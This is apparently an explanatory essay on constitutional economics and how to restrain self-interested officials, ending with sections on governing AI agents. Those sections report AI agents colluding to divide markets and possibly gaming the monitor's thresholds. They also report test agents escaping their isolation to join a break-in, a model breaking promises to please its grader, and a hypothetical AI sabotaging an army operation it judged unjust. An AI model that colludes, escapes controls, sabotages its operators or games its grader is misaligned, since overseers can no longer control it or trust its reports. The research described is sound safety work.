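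The calculation overstates the benefit of strict rules if officials can do harm that the rule does not cover. If half of a knave's harm falls outside the rule, the same rule blocks only three-eighths of the total, and a rise in the share of knaves from 10 to just over 16 per cent cancels the benefit. Bowles has this problem in mind when he says that a heavier penalty would have stopped the false sick calls but might not have produced brave firemen. The same problem arises in judging.

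Kogelmann rejected the usual defences of homo economicus in 2015 but defended knavish constitutions in 2023. His first claim is that political activity turns people into knaves under every constitution. If that is right, a lenient constitution cannot preserve the virtue that Frey wants to protect. Hume gives some reason to believe his claim when he argues that party members approve of conduct that would shame them in private. But politics could corrupt some people under lenient rules and more people under strict ones, so this claim alone does not answer Frey.

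Kogelmann's second claim is that constitutions with knavish constraints cultivate virtue better than constitutions without them. The constraints may do this by forming habits. Aristotle, whom Bowles quotes, thought that legislators make citizens good by giving them good habits, and a minister who must publish her expenses every month may come to find padding them unthinkable. Rules can also reassure decent officials that their colleagues will not take advantage of them, as the light fine did in the earlier prisoner's dilemma. But Brennan and Hamlin's model suggests that penalties that often fall on the innocent may destroy virtue.

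The experiments do not settle the matter. The second Colombian fine supports Kogelmann and the German bonus supports Frey, but both games were far too short for anyone to form a habit. Kogelmann's reply does mean that Frey needs evidence that politicians with few constraints stay more virtuous than politicians with many, not just that controlled people behave worse than trusted people in a day-care centre.

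### Referendums as a remedy

Frey's remedy is to let citizens vote directly on laws in referendums, and propose and vote on laws or constitutional changes through initiatives. People who help make the rules should see them as less controlling. Switzerland is a good place to test this because its 26 cantons give citizens different rights to take part.

Frey and colleagues studied tax evasion in the Swiss cantons in 1965, 1970 and 1978. After allowing for tax rates, incomes, audits, fines and several other differences, they found that the share of income people concealed was 7.7 percentage points below average in the most directly democratic cantons and about 4 points above average in those that relied most on elected representatives. The frequency of audits and the size of fines had no statistically significant effect. Three years of data for 26 cantons should give 78 observations, but the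 reported statistics imply that the calculation used only about 50. A larger problem is that cantons did not adopt direct democracy at random. Where people already trusted one another, they may have been more willing both to govern themselves and to pay their taxes.

Other Swiss work is consistent with this. *Tax Morale and Institutions* (2003) uses two surveys of individuals and finds that people in cantons with more direct democracy and local autonomy are more willing in principle to pay tax. Feld and Frey's *Trust Breeds Trust* (2000) describes an unwritten "psychological" contract between taxpayers and the tax authority, which becomes more important as citizens gain rights to participate. These studies make the link between participation and honesty more plausible, but they don't show which causes the other.

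Frey and colleagues' international comparison is less convincing. They contrast trusting tax systems, in which citizens declare their own income, with distrustful ones that deduct tax at source. They place the United States in the trusting group, although American employers have deducted income tax from wages since 1943. Governments may also adopt distrustful systems because evasion is already common.

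Referendums are also a constraint, at least on politicians. In September 1992 Swiss voters rejected two proposals to substantially increase the salaries and staff of their members of parliament. Both would have become law if nobody had called a referendum. *Sustainable Fiscal Policy in a Federal System* (2022) summarises research finding that referendums on public finance led to lower spending and revenue in Swiss cantons and towns. Brennan and Buchanan could have welcomed both results.

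Frey would therefore trust citizens but treat politicians with some suspicion. That may be the right combination, but it fits badly with his hope that a constitution will convey trust in politicians too. If distrust weakens virtue, a legislator who knows that voters can overturn her decisions should become less virtuous. The tax studies don't test this, because they measure only the honesty of citizens.

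Referendums are also an incomplete check on power. Kogelmann points out that Frey proposes them in place of two chambers and the separation of powers, which would leave legislators with wide discretion. Voters can reject a pay rise, but they cannot examine every contract and appointment. They can also misuse power themselves. In 2009 about 57 per cent of Swiss voters approved a ban on new minarets, which mainly burdened a small religious minority. A voter who feared being in such a minority would want courts or a higher voting threshold as well as a right to take part.

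## Who writes and enforces the rules

A designer who assumes that everyone acts from private interest has to assume it of the judges who would protect that minority, and of whoever drafted the constitution they apply. She can appoint somebody to watch the judges, but then somebody has to watch the watcher, and so on without end. Gordon Tullock, Buchanan's co-author on *The Calculus of Consent*, stated the problem in 1987, in a line that Farrant and Paganelli quote: "Something must enforce those rules, and whatever enforces them is itself unbounded."

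In the first prisoner's dilemma above, a fine of more than $20 made both players keep their agreement, as long as someone collected it. Suppose the official responsible for collecting a $25 fine will accept a $10 bribe to overlook a breach. The real penalty is then $10, which is too little to make a player keep the agreement if they expect the other to break it. A supervisor could punish the official, but the supervisor may also take bribes.

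### Where Buchanan stops assuming self-interest

Farrant and Paganelli argue that Buchanan drops behavioural symmetry when he reaches the constitution. His rules restrain knaves in everyday politics, but he doesn't explain why the people who write and enforce those rules would do so honestly, so he must be relying on their public spirit. On this reading he is closer to Musgrave than to Hume, because he trusts the people who write and enforce the rules that bind officials, much as Musgrave trusts the officials themselves.

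They find support in Buchanan's metaphors. He and Brennan compared constitutional limits to railings on a cliff and to a dog's fence or chain, and he wanted a muzzle for Musgrave's tiger. A fence holds a dog regardless of what the dog wants or who built it, but a constitutional limit restrains a minister only while other people act on it. In *The Power to Tax*, Brennan and Buchanan acknowledged that their whole argument assumes the rules can be enforced, but they did not say who would enforce them or why.

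The accusation of inconsistency is a little harsh. A client can draft a contract as if her builder were dishonest without assuming that the court is dishonest too. But she needs some reason to think the court is more reliable than the builder, and Buchanan needs to give his readers the same kind of reason.

### Drafters who cannot foresee their own interests

The veil of uncertainty gives selfish drafters one reason to write fair rules, because they cannot tell how a lasting rule will affect them. Farrant and Paganelli reply that a knave would never volunteer to go behind a veil. This is a good objection to Rawls, because people have to imagine his veil. It is weaker against Buchanan, whose drafters really don't know the future.

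Their other objection is stronger. Once the future arrives, people can see where their interests lie, and a knave has no reason to obey a rule just because it was chosen fairly. Suppose an assembly of 100 has required 60 votes for a budget, and ten years later 55 members want to pass one. All 55 know what they would gain by ignoring the rule, and the judge who rules on the dispute knows who appointed her and who might promote her. Uncertainty can therefore help explain why selfish people would write good rules, but not why they would enforce them.

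Anthony de Jasay, a Hungarian-born economist and one of Buchanan's sharpest critics, held that people act on the same assumptions in constitutional politics as in ordinary politics, according to *No Salvation through Constitutions* (2015). Econlib reports his reason, which is that agreeing on a general rule means agreeing on its probable effects on who gets what. This is true only where people can estimate those effects, which is harder when a rule takes effect after a delay or stays in force for a long time.

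### Hume's balance of knaves

Hume's guardians watch one another, so there is no final guardian whom everybody must trust. In his British example, members of the House of Commons refrained from stripping the crown of its powers because they hoped it would appoint them to an office.

Suppose taking over those powers would be worth 1,000 to the Commons, or 2 to each of its 500 members. The crown can defeat the takeover by giving 251 members posts worth 3 each. This costs the crown 753, less than the 1,000 it would lose. If 100 members would oppose the takeover on principle, the crown needs to buy only another 151, at a cost of 453. An anti-corruption law that abolished the posts but left the Commons just as ambitious would upset the balance. Hume warned in another essay that removing only some vices can make matters worse.

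A crown that can buy 251 votes to defend its own powers could also buy 251 votes to abolish the powers of the Commons. A far-sighted knave would refuse to sell, because nobody will pay for his vote once the Commons has no power. But a member who plans to retire next year would take the money, and so would one who expects the others to sell anyway.

Farrant and Paganelli think Hume also avoids the problem of the knavish author, because no single person or body wrote the British constitution. It grew out of centuries of bargaining between rivals. They quote William Paley, an eighteenth-century clergyman and philosopher, who compared the constitution to an old mansion that successive owners had altered and repaired. Hume thought anyone powerful enough to take it apart and rebuild it would already be an absolute monarch, and he gave Oliver Cromwell as an example.

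This overstates the role of history. The same clash of interests led to civil war in England and absolute monarchy in France. People also deliberately wrote important parts of the British constitution, such as the Bill of Rights of 1689, and Hume himself published a detailed design for a republic in 1752. His defence of the balance he admired depended partly on honest members of parliament, as his essay on parliament's independence shows. A country drafting a constitution today can learn from him that rivals should share the drafting, so that each can strike out clauses that favour the others.

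### A state that holds the key

De Jasay's main objection is that a state with a monopoly of law enforcement can always free itself from the rules that bind it. *The State* made this argument in the same year that *The Reason of Rules* was published. Ulysses had a crew to keep him tied to the mast, whereas de Jasay compares the state to a lady who wears a chastity belt while her lord is at war but hangs the key on her own bedpost.

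He thought a constitutional court would not solve this, because it must belong either to civil society or to the state. If it belongs to civil society, the state can coerce it or appoint a more agreeable one. If it belongs to the state, its members will in time come to think as the government does. He pointed out that the US Supreme Court obstructed Franklin Roosevelt's economic legislation until 1937 and then gave way. He also said that in 1981, when French socialists had a large majority and wanted to nationalise the banks, everyone understood that the Constitutional Council might not survive if it threw out the bill.

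De Jasay returned to the problem in Cato Unbound's *Government, Bound or Unbound?* (2008). He argued that if a king makes a kind of rule that the constitution forbids, the king himself would have to punish the breach. Dividing government into branches, he wrote, separates its functions but not its armed force. Michael Munger replied that power can be like a door with three locks and three people who each hold one key. De Jasay answered in Cato Unbound's *The Possibility of Limited Government* (2008) that only one of the three "carries a gun".

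Germany's special fund shows how a government can legally change the rules that constrain it. The fund needed a constitutional amendment, which the outgoing Bundestag passed in March 2025 with the necessary two-thirds majority. A week later a new Bundestag met, in which two opposition parties together had enough seats to block such an amendment.

Even so, de Jasay goes too far when he calls formal limits "ultimately irrelevant". He admits that they cause delay, which can be a serious obstacle. A majority with a 70 per cent chance of surviving each year has only a 34 per cent chance of lasting three years, so a rule that delays it for three years will usually outlast it. His French example is also weaker than it looks, because the Constitutional Council rejected the nationalisation bill in January 1982 over its terms for compensating shareholders, and the government had to improve them before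 it could nationalise anything.

He also argues that constitutions forbid only what governments do not much want to do, and cites the absence of limits on taxation as evidence. But the American constitution forbids taxes on exports, and in 1998 the Supreme Court stopped the federal government from collecting a harbour charge on exported goods. A ban on one tax is much narrower than a cap on all of them, but the government obeyed the court even though the court had no means of forcing it to.

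### People who refuse to go along

One reason for such obedience is that every ruler needs soldiers, tax collectors and clerks to carry out his orders. De Jasay accepts that even a dictator depends on circles of supporters. A limit can therefore hold if enough people would withdraw their support from a ruler who broke it.

In *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law*, Weingast (1997) treats enforcing a constitution as a coordination problem among citizens. To see why coordination is hard, suppose a ruler breaks the constitution by taking 3 from each of two groups, A and B (the numbers are invented). A group loses 1 by resisting, and resistance works only if both groups resist.

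| | B resists | B submits |
|---|---|---|
| **A resists** | A loses 1, B loses 1 | A loses 4, B loses 3 |
| **A submits** | A loses 3, B loses 4 | A loses 3, B loses 3 |

A does better by resisting if it sees more than a one-in-three chance that B will resist too. A clear written limit can raise that expectation even if nobody is virtuous, because both groups will recognise the same act as a breach. But a clever ruler will take 3 from B alone and give 1 of it to A. If A then helps B, it loses 1 instead of gaining 1. If A is selfish, it will help only if it expects to need B's help later and values that help at more than 2. A permanent majority with no such expectation will not defend a minority unless some of the majority care about the minority or the constitution.

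Hadfield and Weingast (2014), in *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law*, extend this approach to law in general. In their account, ordinary people enforce rules by refusing to deal with offenders, and an institution such as a court coordinates them by announcing what counts as an offence. The institution's rules must be clear, stable, open and general for this to work. They concede they cannot yet say how to create such an order where none exists.

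*An Economic Analysis of Magna Carta* lists conditions that economists think a constitution must meet to enforce itself, including clear public limits on the ruler and a bargain that benefits both the ruler and the citizens. By its account, the later reissues of the charter met these conditions and constrained the crown, but the original of 1215 did not. Only the original had official guardians, 25 barons who could seize King John's castles if he broke his word, but it lasted about ten weeks.

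Citizens may matter less than this theory implies. According to *The Administrative Foundations of Self-Enforcing Constitutions*, constitutional rules have often had no effect on whether rulers respect rights, and historical evidence suggests that this depends instead on administrators, whom rulers need to carry out their policies. If a breach needs the help of 20 officials, and each independently has a 10 per cent chance of refusing, there is an 88 per cent chance that at least one will refuse. A little virtue spread across many offices can therefore prevent many breaches, as long as the ruler cannot replace the officials who refuse.

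In October 1973 President Nixon ordered his attorney general to dismiss the prosecutor who was investigating him. The attorney general refused and resigned. His deputy also refused and left office, and the next official in line carried out the order. The two refusals showed the public that something was badly wrong. Public anger then forced Nixon to accept a new prosecutor.

Citizens also have to want limits on the state. The philosopher Gerald Gaus, in *Our Moral Sense and the Extensive State* (Cato Unbound, 2008), accepts de Jasay's point that such limits have failed, but thinks de Jasay focuses too much on interests. He distinguishes conventional rules, which an authority may change without complaint, from moral rules, which it may not. People who see a spending limit as merely conventional, and welfare payments as a matter of fairness, will not protest in the streets to defend the limit.

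### Whether a democracy can change its constitution

Brennan and Buchanan address motives in the last chapter of *The Reason of Rules*, where they ask whether constitutional revolution is possible in a democracy. They exclude coups and insist on reforms that everybody could accept. Two of the obstacles they discuss also appear in the land-reform example. People can often see that they will lose, and those who would gain may hope to take what they want without paying for it.

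They consider a third obstacle harder to overcome. Nobody can patent a good constitution the way an inventor can patent a machine, so someone who spends a year designing one gets the same benefit as everyone who did nothing. A selfish person will therefore not bother. They concede that economists who assume only self-interest have no answer to this, and that hope for reform requires people to place some value on the good of the whole community.

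They then have to explain why such people ended up with bad rules in the first place. They argue that public spirit achieves more for the same sacrifice when people choose rules, because a rule binds everybody. Suppose each of 1,000 taxpayers values every dollar that reaches the poor at a fifth of a cent. A taxpayer who gives $100 alone gets 20 cents' worth of satisfaction. A rule that makes all 1,000 give $100 is worth $200 to her and still costs her only $100, so she would vote for it even though she would refuse to give alone.

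This explains well how a weak motive could support a good rule, but not who would work to get the rule adopted. If six months of campaigning raised the chance of adopting it by one percentage point, the campaign would be worth $1 to her. Brennan and Buchanan end by hoping for a new "civic religion" that would revive the eighteenth century's scepticism about government. They refuse to do roughly what Hume's admirers recommend, which is to rely on slow social evolution to improve the rules. Boettke and Lemke, in *Constitutional Hopes and Post-Constitutional Fears*, think Buchanan was closer to the evolutionary view than he admitted.

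### The constitutional attitude

Buchanan called the missing motive a "constitutional attitude", meaning a readiness to look at political questions in terms of the rules and to take responsibility for them. In a 1989 essay he went further and said that every citizen has an ethical duty to join in discussion of the constitution, a duty that obeying the law does not fulfil. He feared that if nobody thought about inherited rules, they would erode over time and some people would exploit them.

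Dold and Petersen (2021), in *Stability of the liberal order, moral learning, and constitutional choice*, express the idea as a formula. Person i's satisfaction is

Uᵢ = fᵢ(πᵢ) + θᵢgᵢ(Rᵢ),

where πᵢ is what she gets for herself, Rᵢ is her regard for the public good, and θᵢ is the weight she gives it. Homo economicus has a θ of zero. They add that θᵢ depends on what she expects other people's θ to be, which makes her resemble the conditional cooperators in the Zurich experiment. People must also roughly agree on what the public good is, or their efforts will pull in different directions.

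Dold and Petersen complain that Buchanan says too little about where θ comes from, though he gives some hints. He thought people contribute more in small groups, so he wanted to move power away from central government. He also thought education helps people imagine better versions of themselves, and that someone who has learned to set rules for his own life can more easily imagine better rules for society. Dold and Petersen reply that people seldom form their characters by private decisions of this sort, because families, communities and political institutions shape them first. They propose borrowing Aristotle's view that people learn by practice to stand back from their desires and judge them. They think citizens develop this attitude better when lawmakers treat them as moral agents and let them take part in politics. Frey recommended referendums for much the same reason.

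This leaves a circular problem, because people learn the attitude from good institutions but need it to create them. Brennan and Buchanan themselves noticed part of this when they remarked that constitutional reform is easiest in countries where limits on government have already worked.

*Constitutional artisans* traces the exchange of ideas between Buchanan and the American political scientist Vincent Ostrom. Ostrom began from the self-interested choosers of *The Calculus of Consent*, and Buchanan took from him the notion of "artifactual man", a being who partly makes himself. From the mid-to-late 1990s Ostrom increasingly criticised Buchanan for relying on rational choice theory to explain how people make constitutions. He and his wife, the political scientist Elinor Ostrom, described every political order as a risky "Faustian bargain" (Ostrom and Ostrom 2004), in which people who want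 order must give some among them the means to coerce the rest. If so, no design can remove the risk, and citizens have to know enough about their institutions to keep watching those who hold that power.

### How much virtue, and in whom

Brennan and Buchanan's approach does not require most ministers and legislators to be virtuous, but it does require some virtue in other people. The people who draft the rules need the most, because they must work for months for a benefit that everyone will share. A country needs few such people, and a desire for fame may motivate them in place of virtue if rivals can check what they write.

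Judges and senior officials need enough virtue to refuse an unlawful order even when they would suffer for it. A constitution can make refusal less risky by protecting them from dismissal, though this also protects corrupt judges. A country that economises on scarce virtue, in Robertson's sense, should use it in these posts.

Citizens need less virtue than the people who write and enforce the rules, but more of them need it. A slight preference for fair rules is enough for citizens to vote for one. They need more virtue to defend people they dislike against a government that offers them a share of the proceeds, and no arrangement of rival powers will supply it if the majority expects never to need such help itself. De Jasay made a version of this point in Cato Unbound, where he argued that the purest and strongest limits on government come from taboo, and that an unreasoned horror of repeated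 deficits had restrained governments for about 150 years before Keynes. Brennan and Buchanan's civic religion would be a similar taboo supported by arguments, but de Jasay feared that once people start reasoning about a taboo, their interests will lead them to find reasons to abandon it.

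## Rules for AI agents whose motives are unknown

A taboo restrains only those who feel bound by it, and nobody knows whether an AI agent would. An AI agent is an AI system that takes a series of actions towards a goal with little human direction. *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment* (Ghoroghi, 2026) applies Buchanan and Tullock's two levels of choice to buildings and cities. Agents there come from different suppliers and act for people with different interests, but they increasingly have to share the same heating and power.

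Suppose three AI agents bargain over tonight's temperature in a rented flat. The tenant's agent pushes for warmth, the landlord's for low bills, and the electricity network's for lower demand in the early evening. The agents are choosing within rules. The people they act for make a constitutional choice when they fix the range of temperatures open to bargaining and decide how hard that range will be to change. These people are behind a fairly thick veil of uncertainty, since nobody knows what energy will cost over the 25 years a renovation has to pay for itself.

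Ghoroghi adapts Buchanan and Tullock's cost criterion to decide which rules should be hard to change. He compares the worst harm that the people present could do to others, such as future tenants, if a rule were easy to change with the worst harm that rigidity and delay could cause if it were hard to change. Like maximin, this comparison ignores how likely either disaster is, but it at least includes the disasters that a precaution can cause.

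### Two meanings of "constitution"

AI companies also use the word "constitution", but in a different sense. In Constitutional AI, a method that Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model criticises and revises its own answers using written principles, and the company trains it on the results. Anthropic has since published a constitution for its Claude models that describes the character it wants them to have.

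Ghoroghi separates the two meanings of "constitution" by what each governs. Anthropic's document shapes the dispositions of one company's models during training, to try to produce something like virtue. Ghoroghi wants buildings to depend less on virtue, so his rules would apply while agents are at work and determine what every agent may do, whoever built it and whatever it is inclined to do.

### The case for shaping character

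Anthropic's constitution, in the version of January 2026, relies mostly on explaining values and on good judgement, with a short list of absolute prohibitions. The company's reason is partly that no list of rules can cover every case, but it also worries that training on a narrow rule may affect conduct elsewhere. If Anthropic trained Claude always to recommend professional help to unhappy people, even when that did not suit them, the model might learn to put protecting itself above helping. This would resemble crowding out in people, though it would come from training rather than resentment.

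In *The importance of AI character*, published by the research organisation Forethought, MacAskill and Davidson (2026) define "character" as stable dispositions that affect how an agent handles ethically significant situations. They expect AI agents to advise political leaders, run organisations and work for armies, often with missing or contradictory instructions. In 1983 a Soviet officer, Stanislav Petrov, saw a satellite warning of an American nuclear attack. Protocol required him to report it, but he correctly judged that it was a false alarm and did not. AI agents in the roles described above will sometimes face decisions of similar importance.

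A hypothetical case shows how a list of prohibitions can fail. A general who is planning a coup tells the agent managing a new regiment to make the regiment loyal to him alone and capable of breaking the law. The agent obeys the law, but no rule forbids it to build other AI systems that don't, so it carries out the order. An agent trained to care about the purpose of the law might recognise the coup, refuse and report him.

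A single model's character matters more than any one official's because the model can be copied. In the earlier example of an unlawful order that needed 20 officials, the chance that at least one would refuse was 88 per cent, because each decided independently. If copies of one model hold all 20 posts, they will probably all comply or all refuse, and the chance of any refusal may fall to about 10 per cent. Using models from several companies would help if their training had not given them the same faults.

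MacAskill and Davidson also give the main objection to their view, that competition and human instructions will leave a company little room to choose its AI's character. Customers may prefer an AI that does as they ask, and those who dislike its scruples can often get round them, for instance by splitting a task into innocent-looking parts. They reply that companies with quite different cultures survive in the same market, and that constitutional crises are too rare for customers to choose a product by how it behaves in one, so a company can train its AI to behave well in a crisis without losing much business. Brennan and Hamlin made a similar argument about voters, who give up almost nothing by choosing on moral grounds. But if crises are too rare to affect customers' choices, a company would also lose little business when its AI behaved badly in one, and it would have few real cases to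 learn from.

### Rivals or complements

Ghoroghi calls character training and outside rules complements because "no polity has ever relied on good character alone". That is a good reason for having both, but each can make the other less valuable. Suppose 10 per cent of agents would use some power to do 800 units of harm each, an average of 80 across all agents. Better training that halved this share would prevent 40 units per agent. If an outside rule already blocked three-quarters of the harm, the same training would prevent only 10. A designer who knew exactly how well the rule worked might therefore put less effort into character training, while one who did not know would want the training in case the rule worked less well than expected.

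Character training and external rules are complements in the strict sense if training makes agents easier to govern. MacAskill and Davidson suggest that an AI with the wrong goals might still cooperate if it were highly averse to risk. A designer could secure such an agent's cooperation with a modest reward, even if it had no concern for the common good, whereas a less risk-averse agent would gamble on seizing control.

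Strong moral views can also make an agent harder to govern. In another of their cases, an army uses an AI with an exemplary character, which reasonably judges an operation to be unjust and sabotages it. The government then replaces it with a rival model that simply follows orders. In the alternative version, the AI has a good character but also follows clear, publicly tested rules about which military work it will do, and it helps with the operation. MacAskill and Davidson do not claim that helping is right. But the case shows why an employer might value predictability as well as virtue, and why a company that wants its models to keep their scruples might have to write some of those scruples down as rules.

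### Fining firms that collude

*Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct test of outside rules on AI agents. The researchers put agents in charge of two competing firms, each of which repeatedly chose how much of two goods to produce. Prices fell as the firms' total output rose, so the firms could raise their profits by dividing the market, with each leaving one of the goods largely to the other. Earlier researchers had found that profit-seeking firms run by language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, divided markets this way without being told to and without exchanging messages.

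Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues used three models, GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Both firms ran on the same model in three configurations and on different models in the other three. The researchers ran each of the six configurations 15 times under each of three regimes, for a total of 90 runs per regime.

Under one regime the firms simply pursued profit. Under another, the researchers added a written ban on collusion to the prompt, the text a model receives before it acts. Under the last, a simple program monitored output and market shares for signs that the firms were dividing the market. It could issue a warning, then fines of 35, 75 and 100 per cent of a round's profit, with a minimum of $200, and as a last resort it could suspend a firm from the market. A firm could also earn back its good standing. Before each round, both firms received a notice of their current status,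 the penalties and how to recover.

The researchers scored collusion from 0 to 4, where 4 meant severe collusion. They based the score on how much the firms specialised and how much one firm dominated each good, compared with what two independent profit-seekers would do.

| | No rule | Written ban | Monitoring and sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
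| Runs with strong or severe collusion | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Average collusion score | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Average total profit | 79,829 | 76,711 | 66,815 |

Severe collusion fell from 45 runs to 40 under the ban, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Under sanctions it fell to five runs, and the average score fell in all six configurations. The ban's effect depended on the model. Where both firms ran on Grok-4 Fast, the score fell from 3.20 to 2.40, but with GPT-5 Mini it rose from 2.93 to 3.60. The ban may have drawn attention to a profitable strategy that the agents would otherwise have used less, though the experiment cannot confirm this.

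The reasoning behind the sanctions is the one Hume recommended for knaves. Let Δπ be the extra profit a firm makes in each round by colluding, p the chance that the evidence leads to a sanction, and S the expected loss from that sanction. Collusion does not pay if

pS ≥ Δπ.

If colluding brings in an extra 200 and the program catches it one time in four, the sanction has to cost the firm at least 800. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues stress that under these conditions an agent can obey the rule without respecting it. But the threat alone was seldom enough. The program took some action in 81 of the 90 runs, issuing 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions.

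This is strong evidence that sanctions can change what such agents do, but weaker evidence that the firms stopped colluding. The program looked for much the same patterns that the researchers later used to score collusion, so the agents might have learned to avoid those patterns while holding output down in some other way. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that agents may learn to game fixed thresholds. The fall in profit suggests more competition, but part of it came from the fines. Some of the difference between the sanctions and the ban may also be due to the notices, which gave firms feedback in every round, as the ban did not.

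The experiment also doesn't compare sanctions with character. The ban was only an instruction in the prompt, next to another instruction to make money, and nobody had trained the models to follow it. Testing Anthropic's approach would require training models to compete fairly, then having them play the same game with and without fines.

### Advice from an AI that may be hostile

Fines worked in the simulated markets because the researchers had told the agents what to want. Fudenberg and Liang (2025), in *Friend or Foe*, ask how far to rely on an AI that may want what its user wants or the exact opposite. In their example, a hospital knows from past records that a risky treatment would help 40 per cent of patients, but it does not know which ones. It scores 1 for treating someone who needs the treatment, −1 for treating someone who does not, and 0 for leaving a patient untreated. Without advice,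 it treats nobody and scores 0, because treatment would leave most patients worse off.

The hospital can give the AI another fact, which divides the patients into groups of 40 and 60 per cent. In the best case, the smaller group contains exactly the people who need treatment. A helpful AI reports this, and the hospital treats that group and gets an average score of 0.4.

A hostile AI could report instead that nobody in the smaller group needs treatment and that two-thirds of the larger group do. Two-thirds of 60 per cent is 40 per cent, so the report matches the hospital's records and the hospital cannot detect the lie. The hospital then treats everyone in the larger group, none of whom needs it, and scores −0.6.

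The hospital can think of α, the weight it puts on the worst case, as the chance that the AI is hostile. Sharing the full information is then worth 0.4(1 − α) − 0.6α, or 0.4 − α, so it is better than sharing nothing only if α is below 0.4. The earlier threshold for taking away an official's discretion is also 0.4 here, since B is 0.4 and H is 0.6.

More usefully, Fudenberg and Liang show that the hospital has a better choice than all or nothing. It can give the AI a fact that picks out just under 20 per cent of patients. A helpful AI can then identify up to that many people who need treatment, for a score of about 0.2. A hostile AI can get the same number treated wrongly, for a score of about −0.2, but it cannot mislead the hospital about the rest. The hospital will treat the remaining patients, just over 80 per cent of the total, only if at least half of them seem to need it. That would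 be more than 40 per cent of all patients, which contradicts the records.

| Weight on the worst case | Full information | Partial information | No information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0 | 0.04 | 0 |
| 0.6 | −0.20 | −0.04 | 0 |

Partial information is the best choice when α, the weight on the worst case, is between a third and a half. This result depends on the 40 per cent figure. If only 30 per cent of patients needed treatment, the hospital could gain or lose at most 0.3, and each step towards trusting the AI would add as much to the possible loss as to the possible gain. The hospital should then share everything if α is below a half and nothing if α is above a half.

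The hospital is protected by limiting how many patients the AI can affect and by checking its report against facts the hospital already has. This protection doesn't depend on rewards or penalties, so it suits the malicious official whom Kornhauser thought worse than a knave, and whom fines may not deter. An AI whose goals merely differ from the hospital's would usually do less damage than the model assumes. The best case is also optimistic, because it requires both that the extra fact be a good guide to who needs treatment and that the AI be willing to help. The hospital still has to choose α, which is hard to do for a system whose motives nobody can observe.

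### What an AI agent can lose

Designers can steer a knave because they know roughly what he wants. Hume's member of parliament hopes for an office, and Kant's devils want to survive. Ghoroghi observes that sanctions influence agents only to the extent that they value what the institution controls. An agent told to maximise profit values profit, at least while it follows that instruction. An agent whose training has given it some other aim may be indifferent to a fine or consider it worth paying.

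Punishment is also difficult if the offender can start again. *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (Törnberg, 2026) argues that human institutions often rely on lasting identities, whereas an agent can be copied, replaced or reconfigured. Suppose a trader can make 30 by cheating a customer, but would lose a good name worth 2 on each of his next 50 deals. He would lose 100, so he stays honest. If an operator can relaunch a disgraced agent under a new name for 5, cheating pays. Suspending the old agent then achieves nothing, and it is unclear whether the agent would even regard its own replacement as a loss.

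Törnberg would therefore hold identifiable people or organisations accountable for the agents they operate, and keep records of what each agent did and which model it ran on. Operators have money and reputations to lose, so rule-makers can again design for the knave, a self-interested actor whom penalties can deter. Operators would still need a way to control their agents.

Törnberg opens with an incident that shows how hard that can be. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing about 1,200 agents on cybersecurity tasks, and each was supposed to work in isolation. The agents found an unauthorised way to communicate, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and divided up the work. About 700 of them joined a break-in at Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, to find out how the tests worked. A designer who assumed the agents were selfish in the ordinary sense would have had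 little reason to expect this, because the agents could not spend anything they took.

An alternative to penalising forbidden actions is to prevent them. Ghoroghi would place a check between an agent's decision and the equipment that carries it out. If the tenant's agent asks for a temperature outside the permitted range, the heating does not respond, whatever the agent's motives. Engineers already use such checks to override unsafe controllers, but Ghoroghi's would be accountable to people with conflicting interests, and its decisions would have to come with reasons and be open to appeal.

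He acknowledges that the check has limits. It relies on a computer model of the building, which may be wrong. Refusing a command does not stop a flat from getting cold, so a safe default has to take over. Agents that share limited capacity may also rush to use it before the others do, even if each request is harmless. The break-in at Hugging Face revealed a more basic problem, because the agents got round their isolation, which was itself a barrier of this kind. A barrier is still the best protection against agents that no penalty would deter, but someone has to watch for attempts to escape it.

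### Models that aim to please their grader

Some AI systems may have a motive that a designer can identify. In reinforcement learning, an automatic grader scores a model's attempts at a task, and training strengthens the behaviour that scores well. A model can then learn to pursue high scores instead of the result its developers wanted. Researchers find this hard to detect because, whenever the grader rewards what the developers want, such a model behaves identically to one that pursues the intended result.

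*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to separate them. The researchers trained two copies of the same model, each on thousands of invented documents such as news articles and company memos. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leaders prefer honesty. The other learned the reverse. Both were then given a programming task that they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor. If the model was motivated by the leaders' preferences, the first copy should have kept the promise more often.

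They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a training run that aimed to improve its abilities and included no safety training. The table gives the share of attempts in which the model broke its promise.

| Stage of training | Believed the grader rewards finishing | Believed the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% |
| Later | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78. The later model sided with the grader against the company's own leaders, and often gave the grader's preferences as its reason. Højmark and colleagues separately measured how training gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model, to cheat on tests affected its behaviour. Its average shift towards the grader's supposed preferences rose from 33 to 86 percentage points.

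Such a model is the nearest thing in AI to Hume's knave. Its interest is known, and when it believed that honesty would be rewarded, it broke its promise only 9 per cent of the time. Good grading is not enough, however, because the model has no reason to behave well where it thinks nobody is grading, and it has a reason to exploit the grader's mistakes. Kant's devils have the same weakness. The figures show that ordinary training for ability can move a model in this direction, but they do not show how often models in public use behave this way, because o3 had not yet had safety training at these stages.

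Brennan and Buchanan worried that competition for office selects the people who most want to exploit it. Training similarly selects among an AI's possible ways of behaving. Højmark and colleagues expect further training to favour pleasing the grader, because that works on many tasks. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) offers a mathematical framework for measuring which pressures in training make a trait more common. If the framework proves reliable, developers could address the cause of a bad trait before it spreads, which no constitution for people can do.

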